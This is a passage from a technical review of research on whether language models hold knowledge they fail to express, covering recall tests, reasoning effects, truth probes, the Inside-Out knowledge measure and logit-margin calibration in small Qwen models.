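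Two other studies make it harder to say what a correct completion measures. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also favours the old location when the character cannot be mistaken about where the object is. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components in another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, that track whether a belief differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond to photographs that no longer match the scene. A model might therefore pass by detecting that a record is out of date, whether or not the record is a belief. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

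### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

This doubt is weaker for obscure facts, because a general habit is unlikely to produce the right name. Calderon and colleagues, who distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall, built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

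Each fact comes with ten tasks. Two test encoding by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia passage after the words "along with bassist". In the other, it reads the passage up to the previous sentence and then answers a question about the bassist's name. Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

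Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers per task from each of 13 models, over four million in all, and used another model to mark them. They counted a fact as encoded if the model succeeded on either encoding task, and as known only if it succeeded on all four recall questions. They turned reasoning off for the encoding tasks so that a model couldn't work out the answer, and ran the recall questions both with and without reasoning. The results for five of the models, as percentages of the facts, were as follows.

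| Model | Neither encoded nor known | Encoded but not known | Known only with reasoning | Known without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The remaining 1% or less are facts that a model got right by reasoning although it had failed both encoding tasks. Five of the 13 models encoded over 95% of the facts, and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98.1%. Most of these five models' errors were failures to recall facts they had encoded. The larger of the two Gemma3 models left far fewer facts unencoded than the smaller one, but the share of facts that it encoded and could not recall was more than twice as large.

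The counting rule exaggerates the gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without the passage, and each result is independent. It would count as encoding 99% of the facts, which requires one success in two, but as knowing only 66%, which requires four in four. Results for the same fact are far from independent, so the real distortion is smaller. The method still identifies facts that a model usually supplies when it continues the passage but usually gets wrong when asked, though its estimate of how common they are depends partly on the rule.

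Recall fails most often for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. The counting rule could account for some of this contrast too, since it magnifies small differences in accuracy. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

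Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the article, and 74% when they reversed it. Here both figures are based on two questions per fact, so the rule does not bias the comparison. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and many have taken it to mean that a model stores the link in only one direction. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can handle the relation.

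Calderon and colleagues argue that the link exists in both directions and only recall fails. They found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and were easier for nine models. But the options include the band's name, so a model that could only get from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson could still answer by checking which of the listed bands leads to him. Some options are also easy to rule out. For example, one of the four is Friends Again, but the question says that Paterson formed the band with former members of Friends Again. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the fact is stored somewhere, but they don't settle whether the model has a link from Paterson to the band.

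### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Any benefit is surprising, because a question such as where Oasis played their first show has no steps to work through.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason. They used three models whose reasoning a user can switch on and off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. The questions came from two sets of 1,000. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult questions of many kinds, and EntityQuestions uses fixed templates, such as who wrote a given book.

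They drew 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of the n answers are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs, and three of them miss the correct answer. So pass@2 is 0.5.

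Pass@k helps to show whether reasoning only makes fairly likely answers more frequent or produces answers that the model almost never gives otherwise. In the first case, the model without reasoning should catch up as k grows, while in the second the gap should persist. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened with more attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the success rate at some values of k.

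A model can also get at least one of 100 attempts right by guessing. If it picked at random among fifty years each time, it would have an 87% chance of picking the right one at least once. Gekhman and colleagues limited this problem in EntityQuestions by keeping only templates with many possible answers. Calderon and colleagues also have evidence against guessing as the main explanation. In most of the models trained to reason, switching reasoning on made correct answers more consistent, which a wider spread of guesses would not do. In the Gemma3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, correct answers became less consistent, so a wider spread of guesses may explain much of their improvement.

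Gekhman and colleagues propose that reasoning helps partly because writing more tokens gives the model extra computation. To test this, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the improvement doesn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more filler raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and then lowered it.

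With its own reasoning, the model got 27.9% and 56.9% right on nearly the same questions. Meaningless text therefore provides most of the benefit for a single attempt, but over many attempts it never fully matched real reasoning, which suggests that the content matters too.

The reasoning often mentions facts related to the question, and Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these prime the model to recall the answer, much as thinking about a school can bring back a teacher's name. They had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, extract the facts from each piece of reasoning and delete any that gave the answer. They then gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the question and the remaining facts, with its reasoning switched off. It did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of about the same length.

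For one question, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning it named the wrong man, and with filler it named the seventh king. With a list of facts about the earlier kings, it correctly answered Birendra. The filter allowed facts to mention the right answer if they didn't connect that answer to the question, so some facts could have given the model a hint. A stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer reduced the benefit, but the facts still helped much more than filler.

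Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts a model stated in its reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts in which all the facts were correct, and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. A gap remained between attempts at the same question, so the difference is not only due to hard questions producing both kinds of error. A wrong answer after reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

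### When a prompt reveals knowledge and when it supplies it

A correct answer shows that a model can give it under that prompt. Whether it also shows that the model had the fact when it failed under another prompt depends on what the successful prompt added. At one extreme, a tester could supply the answer by writing "The capital of Australia is Canberra" before asking for the capital. At the other, she could write "Let me think." a hundred times, which adds no information about the capital.

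One criterion is to compare the model with a reader who gets the same prompt and is just as capable, but lacks the fact. The prompt reveals knowledge to the extent that the model does better than this reader. If the model succeeds whenever it has the fact, and otherwise does as well as the reader, then the share of facts that it has is

r = (s − b) / (1 − b),

where s is the model's success rate with the prompt and b is the reader's. Suppose a tester asks for the capitals of many countries and gives the first letter of each. The model gets 90% right, and a reader who knows the main cities but not which are capitals gets 50%. Then r is 0.8, so the hint revealed about 80% of the capitals. As b approaches 1, the prompt supplies the answer and success with it shows nothing about what the model had stored.

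No such reader is available, but a tester can approximate one by giving the model the same kind of help with facts it cannot have learned, such as events after its training ended, and measuring how often it gets them right. Calderon and colleagues' results include a rough version of this check. Gemma3-1B was given the same Wikipedia passages as the other models and failed both encoding tasks for about 86% of the facts, so a weak reader can rarely infer the answer from the passages. A stronger model might infer more, so recent events would make a better test.

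The imaginary reader must lack exactly what the tester wants to attribute to the model. If she wants to show that the model has a link from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money, she should compare it with a reader who has only the link from the band to the bassist. That reader could pass the multiple-choice test, so passing it doesn't show that the model has the reverse link.

A second check is to give the same kind of help where it suggests a wrong answer. If mentioning Canberra in passing leads a model to name it as Australia's capital, the tester should also try mentioning Melbourne. A model that knows the capital should still say Canberra. The verb "thinks" fails this check because it raises scores when Ed is mistaken and lowers them when he isn't, so the improvement comes from the word rather than from better tracking of what Ed saw.

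By these standards, the filler experiment is the clearest case of revealing, because "Let me think." contains no information about a person's wife or record label. The priming experiment is also a good case, because its facts came from the model's own reasoning and a list of earlier kings would not tell a reader who the tenth was. Other reasoning might supply a conclusion that the model had never stored. A model that wrote that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed five years later could work out 1937 without having seen that date. The prompt would then have revealed only the two premises. The low recovery rate for facts that were not encoded suggests that this is uncommon in Calderon and colleagues' test, though they point out that a model may also lack the premises for those facts.

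If a tester tries hundreds of prompts and reports the best one, its score will sometimes be due to luck. She should choose the prompt using one set of facts and measure its accuracy on another. If no prompt draws out a fact, the fact may still be stored in the model, because she can't try every possible prompt.

Even when a different prompt gets a model to state a fact it had missed, researchers cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the original attempt failed during recall or in a late layer.

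## Experiments that find more in hidden states than in answers

When a model gives a wrong answer, researchers can look for the right one in its hidden states, usually with a probe. Probes are often right when the model's answer is wrong, but it is hard to tell what a successful probe has found.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe normally learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, which doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

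The method turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves the model's hidden state for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains the probe to turn the two states into probabilities of being true, p_yes and p_no, by minimising the average over all questions of

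(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term is the consistency condition, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first by outputting 0.5 every time. The terms add up to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for 0.9 and 0.8.

A probe that reversed every answer would score just as well on the training objective, so someone has to decide which output means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice was more accurate on the test questions.

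Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with several questions answered wrongly. One model, UnifiedQA, imitated the errors, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the model's hidden states still contained the right answers and the prompt affected only its output. However, the misleading examples had little effect on most of the models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

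### Other features that satisfy the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition isn't specific to truth. For any property that some questions have and others lack, such as containing the letter z, a probe could set p_yes to 1 and p_no to 0 for questions with the property and do the reverse for the rest. It would get a perfect score of zero while ignoring the answers. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. Whether it does depends on which features stand out most in the hidden states.

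To see what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model whether film reviews were positive, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In a second experiment, each prompt included a random opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have found anything as sophisticated as an opinion, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word Alice used matched the one at the end of the prompt.

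A third experiment is harder to explain that way. The model had to identify the topics of short texts. The prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her answer for the text being classified. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

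These probes resemble the human simulator from the vault example, so adding more logical conditions may not exclude them. A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct information was available in the hidden states. But people can't provide labels for questions they can't answer.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Other researchers trained probes with labels and studied how far they could generalise. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes worked best at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the answer had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the end of the reply and 0.75 for the best score based on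 output probabilities.

Probes trained on one of ten datasets usually did better than chance on the others. But a simple score based on the output logits also did better than chance, and probes rarely beat it on tasks they weren't trained on. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truth instead of one.

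*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) also reports poor transfer from a single dataset. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, lost 25 points on average when applied to other datasets. Training probes on many datasets at once, however, produced evidence of a shared representation of truth. The two findings are compatible because a probe trained on a narrow dataset can rely on cues that exist only there. Probes may also have more than one source of information to read. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) identifies one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and another that depends on evidence in the answer alone.

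A probe can also predict that an answer is wrong without any information about the right one, since it may only need to recognise that the question is hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by having one model read a question and using its hidden states to predict whether another model would answer correctly. Another model's states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models tested on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics.

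This is less surprising because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. When Ashuach and colleagues considered only the questions on which the models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. Their probes read only the question, so the result applies less directly to probes that also read the answer. It still suggests that much of a probe's success can come from how hard a question is for models in general.

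Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem, because they all share the same difficulty. Orgad and colleagues did this on a small scale by sampling 30 answers per question and using the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved by 30 to 40 points in some cases, and the gains were large where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

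Gekhman and colleagues built *Inside-Out* around such comparisons. For a question q and a method S of scoring answers, their measure of knowledge is

K = (1/|Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)].

Here Ω is the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and a plausible but incorrect answer b, |Ω| is the number of pairs, and the sum is over all pairs. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the study used only one.

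Unlike the AUC that researchers usually report, K is calculated separately for each question. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. Its AUC across all questions could be high, since most answers to easy questions are right, but its K would be 0 on every question.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K(internal) > the highest average K(external) + Δ,

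where an external method may use only the model's output probabilities, an internal one may also use its hidden states, and Δ is a margin that excludes chance differences. One good internal method is enough to establish hidden knowledge, but it has to beat every external method, including any that nobody has thought of. Gekhman and colleagues approximated this with three:

- the probability that the model produces the answer;
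- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it.

They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who somebody was married to, who wrote a book, which record label represented a musician, or which company made a product. These have too many possible answers for a guess to succeed often. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. Another model graded the answers, and a check by hand put its accuracy above 99%. For 64% of the questions, the dataset's answer hadn't appeared, so they added it to the candidates.

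The internal method was a linear probe that read the hidden state after the model had processed a question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. Each came with that correct answer and a wrong one sampled with extra randomness. They left out questions the model got wrong because the probe might otherwise have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, instead of which answer was right.

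The probe had a higher average K than all three external methods in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage over the best of them was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative figures, so 40% could mean a K of 0.7 against 0.5. Villuri and colleagues examine the possibility that a better way of using the output probabilities would reduce the gap.

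P(True) was always the best external method, and it did particularly well for Llama. The models could therefore recognise some correct answers that they were unlikely to produce. Gekhman and colleagues compare their results to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and to psychologists' distinction between understanding a word and producing it. But recognition measured by P(True) doesn't count as hidden knowledge, because P(True) is an output.

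When the probe chose among the sampled answers, it was right on 23.7% of questions, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. When the right answer was always among the candidates, the probe chose it on 32.0% of questions and chose a wrong one on the rest. The comparison doesn't include choosing by P(True), which might have produced some of the same improvement.

### Right answers that the model never gives

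On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% under a stricter count, which requires that no correct answer appeared in any wording and that the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a 0.3% chance on each attempt would be missing from all 1,000 only about 5% of the time, so the model hardly ever gives these answers.

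Luck could account for some of these cases. The model got all 1,000 attempts wrong on 56% of the questions, and these cases, 7.2% of all questions, are about 13% of that group. Ranking answers at random would succeed as often if each question had about eight candidate answers. Many questions probably had far more, since a model that doesn't recall a name can guess many others.

The probe might also have learned what the dataset's answers look like. The correct answers in its training data all matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. One could check this by having the probe also rank the dataset's answers to other questions, such as the name of somebody else's spouse. If the probe relied on the facts, it should rank those answers low.

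None of the three models reasoned before answering, although reasoning might have brought out some of these answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that weaker models benefited more from reasoning, which they take as a sign that those models have more hidden knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if reasoning recovered the same answers that a probe had already ranked first.

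### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's answers, together with the dataset's answer "Volvo Buses", which it never produced, gave six candidates. Gekhman and colleagues report these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
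|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" ranks above every incorrect answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks last. The correct answer ranks higher in three of the eight pairs, so K is 0.375. Adjusting for length puts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces the count to two pairs and K to 0.25.

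P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but level with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. It scores "Volvo" above two wrong answers, so it orders five of the eight pairs correctly and K is 0.625. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so it orders all eight pairs correctly and K is 1.

By this measure, Gemma has perfect knowledge of who makes the B58. Yet the probe's scores are meant to be probabilities that an answer is correct, and the highest is 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers.

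One explanation is that the probe is miscalibrated and its scores are too low. A threshold of 0.07 would accept both correct answers and reject the others, but we can pick that number only because we know which answers are correct. Another explanation is that the hidden state provides some evidence for Volvo Buses, but not enough to justify accepting it. To test which is right, a researcher could collect many candidates that the probe scored at about 0.465 and count how many were correct. A rate of 90% would mean the scores are too low, while a rate of about 46% would mean they accurately reflect weak evidence.

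If the evidence is weak, Gemma is like someone who picks "Volvo Buses" in a multiple-choice test but wouldn't say it with any confidence if asked. We might say it has a good idea of the answer, but hesitate to say it knows the answer. Even a perfect K shows only that the correct answers scored higher than the alternatives that happened to be included. If Gemma had also suggested "Volvo Trucks" and the probe had given it 0.1, it would have scored above "Volvo". The probe would then have ranked only nine pairs out of ten correctly, and Gemma would no longer have counted as knowing the answer perfectly.

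K also doesn't measure whether the model can use the information. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. Gemma's hidden state could rank the manufacturers correctly without affecting what Gemma says when asked whether BMW makes buses.

### Looking for the answer before the model gives it

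The probe in *Inside-Out* read the hidden state after the model had received a candidate answer. It could therefore succeed because the model recognised "Volvo Buses" on seeing it, even if Gemma's hidden states contained nothing about Volvo Buses while it was generating its own answer. Ruscio and Thompson looked at an earlier point, just before the model produces the first token of its answer.

Researchers tested eight models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions each. When a model did not rank the correct answer's first token highest, they checked whether that token had scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight decoys, taken from answers to other questions of the same kind. They decoded the hidden states in three ways. Depending on the model and the method, the correct token outscored all the decoys in 23% to 43% of failures. A probe trained on random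 labels did so in 10% to 15%, and guessing among nine options would be right about 11% of the time.

The right token was readable from the hidden states in a substantial minority of failures, but the three decoding methods often disagreed about which ones. All three found it in only 10% to 16% of failures. A claim that a model had a particular answer in its hidden states may therefore depend on the decoding method.

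Ruscio and Thompson also changed the final hidden state to give the right token as much support as it typically has when the model succeeds. This made it the top-ranked token in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of cases, since the model could still continue the name wrongly. The experiment doesn't show that the model had the answer, because the researchers had to know the right token to make the change.

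Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one in which the right token had been about as far behind. Using the simplest decoding method, they found that the readable failures were repaired less often in all eight models, although the difference was clear in only five. If a readable answer were one that the model had almost given, the readable failures should have been the easiest to repair.

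Ruscio and Thompson's test bears on whether the model uses the information the readers find. At the layer where the right token was easiest to read, they removed the part of the hidden state that pointed to it. This reduced the token's final score relative to its rival by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while a random change of the same size changed it by less than 0.1. The later layers therefore seem to have used the information, although it wasn't enough to change the answer. The result is provisional because Ruscio and Thompson still need to verify which questions and layers the test used.

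### Competence in grammar and meaning

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) applies the competence-performance distinction explicitly. It treats a model's outputs as performance and what a probe can read from the model's hidden states as competence. The paper tests both on pairs of sentences. Some differ in grammatical form, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Others differ in meaning, such as a statement that a helmet can absorb shocks and the same statement about a cap.

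For each pair, they compared three methods: asking the model to choose, comparing the probabilities it gave the two sentences, and training a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. The models were base and chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B, and the sentences were in English, Chinese and German.

The probe did best on average, followed by the sentence probabilities and then the prompts. On syntax, the probe scored 97% and prompting scored 56.1%, where guessing would score about 50%. All three methods scored higher on form than on meaning. The chat versions did much better than the base versions when prompted about form, but the two versions had almost the same probe scores. This is what we would expect if post-training mostly helped the models use a grammar they had already learned.

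He and colleagues trained their probe on many sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas the prompts and probabilities they compared it with used no labels. They therefore go too far in concluding that probing could serve as a "reliable ground truth" for competence, and that even the sentence probabilities favoured by Hu and Levy underestimate it.

He and colleagues did try to correct for what the probe might learn by itself. They replaced each sentence's hidden state with a list of random numbers, trained a second probe on those, and multiplied the original score by

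1 + (0.5 − r)/0.5,

where r is the second probe's score. If r is 0.5, the original score stays the same, and if r is 0.6, it falls by a fifth. But random numbers contain no information about the words in a sentence, so this correction can't detect a probe that relies on a telltale word.

One of their own results suggests this happens. On sentences that test ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can fill in, the probe already succeeded at layer 0, before the model had combined any of the words. Since the probe reads only the last token, it must have separated the good sentences from the bad ones by their final words, which it could do without any information about their grammar. Fine-tuning would probably leave such a cue in place, so stable probe scores are weaker evidence of stable competence than they seem.

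A fairer comparison would give the output methods the same labelled sentences. If a classifier trained on the models' output probabilities also scored 97% on syntax, the advantage would have come from the labels rather than from looking inside the model.

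## Experiments that test whether the outputs already contained it

A probe trained on labelled examples has an advantage over a model that answers without seeing any. To show that hidden states contain more information than the outputs, a researcher first has to extract as much as possible from the outputs. Villuri and colleagues did this with a small model whose answers carried no information, and found most of the missing ability in its output logits.

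### A model that always answers YES

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, was given a numbered list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The problems used 30 patterns of argument, each applied to 20 topics. Every problem appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with a foil, a version of that conclusion made invalid by a single edit. Most edits turned a claim into its opposite. Others swapped two words, such as "application" and "module" in a sentence about software.

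The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it scored exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 extra foils, and reversing the order of the options changed nothing. It still mostly answered YES when the question was negated so that NO became the right answer for valid conclusions. It therefore seems to be biased toward the word YES itself rather than toward accepting conclusions.

A linear probe on the model's 18th layer separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 patterns and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each pattern, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a particular argument.

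With no training, the logit margin between YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above foils with an AUC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, so every answer was YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins followed a normal distribution, only about two in a million would be negative.

Raising the margin cutoff for answering YES from zero to about 2.93 fixes most of this. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0% on patterns not used to choose the cutoff. A tester who knows that half the conclusions are valid doesn't need labels, because a cutoff at the median margin worked equally well.

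The AUC shows how much a cutoff can achieve. Suppose the scores of valid conclusions and foils follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The best possible accuracy on a balanced test is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An AUC of 0.887 gives 80.4%, close to the 81.0% that the corrected model achieved. For the probe's AUC of 0.964, the formula gives 89.8%, which is the accuracy it had. The cutoff therefore recovers 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe's. The other nine points are out of its reach, because moving a cutoff can't improve a ranking.

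### Why four worked examples do the same

When the prompt included four worked examples, the model's accuracy rose to 81.9%. The examples mainly shifted all the margins down together, and the average fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. There was little sign that the model had learned from them how to judge arguments, since the AUC of its margins rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples also changed the order of the margins somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the old and new margins, where 1 would mean an identical order.

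The examples came from other patterns of argument, so they gave no information about whether the conclusion in question was valid. They showed the model that NO is often the right answer. The misplaced threshold is a good case of a performance error because Villuri and colleagues could identify it, measure it and remove it in two independent ways.

Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%. No cutoff on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so reasoning must have improved the ranking as well. The model now matched the probe's accuracy, but this doesn't show that it retrieved the verdict the probe had detected, because it may have worked the problem out again.

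This offset appears to arise before preference tuning, which Villuri and colleagues had suspected of separating what a model says from what it computes. The base version of the same model already had margins 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while a base model with 4 billion parameters had almost no offset. The prompt's wording, however, matters a great deal. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew and was near 50% once the offset passed about two standard deviations.

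The bias can also run against Yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured thresholds on questions about whether to act, and 18 of 21 models answered Yes too rarely. It also asked each question with the meanings of Yes and No swapped, to separate a preference for a word from a demand for stronger evidence. If the threshold for one answer is 1.2 in the original version and 0.4 in the swapped one, the average of 0.8 reflects the demand for evidence, and the 0.4 difference between each threshold and that average reflects the preference for a word. Within several families of models, larger models had thresholds closer to zero.

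### Three diagnoses and a maze

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe to find out why.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new cutoff, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Misalignment | about 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
| Absence | low | low | nothing that only reads out the model's existing verdict |

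"Misalignment" here means that the model's hidden states contain the verdict, but the direction that determines its answer doesn't capture it. Villuri and colleagues also call this "concealment", but the term doesn't imply a motive to withhold the verdict. "Absence" means that a linear probe finds nothing beyond what the margin already shows, though a more complex probe might.

Qwen3-0.6B's problem is mostly miscalibration, with some misalignment. The direction used to read out its answer separated valid conclusions from foils about 75% as well as the probe's direction did. By 4 billion parameters, the two directions separated them equally well.

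Some foils in the logic problems look wrong even without the premises, and a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817 when the premises were missing from the input. On foils that swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model does compute something about validity, but the overall AUC overstates how much.

The maze task removes this problem. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left". The model has to determine whether the ant ends up at a given position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another ant's walk, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.5.

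Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On walks of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Villuri and colleagues interpret this as absence of the knowledge. The result is reassuring because it shows that the probing method doesn't find a hidden verdict every time a model fails.

On walks of two or three steps, the AUCs were 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. This result fits Villuri and colleagues' general conclusion less well than the logic result does, although they present it as a smaller version of the same finding. The probe's lead, 0.118, is larger than in the logic task, and by the formula above, the best cutoff on the margin would give an accuracy of only about 56%. So on the task with the best controls, the outputs contained less than half of the above-chance signal that the probe could read.

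### What happens in larger models

The same logic problems gave these results for three sizes of Qwen3:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
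| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The leads come from unrounded figures. The largest model did worse than the middle-sized one in free answers because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this format failure.

The probe's lead in AUC is only 0.008, but the margin's AUC was already so close to 1 that no probe could have beaten it by more than 0.02. A more informative measure is the share of the margin's wrongly ranked pairs that the probe corrects, which is about two-thirds in the smallest model and about two-fifths in the largest. By this measure, the advantage of internal access shrinks much less with model size than the lead in AUC does.

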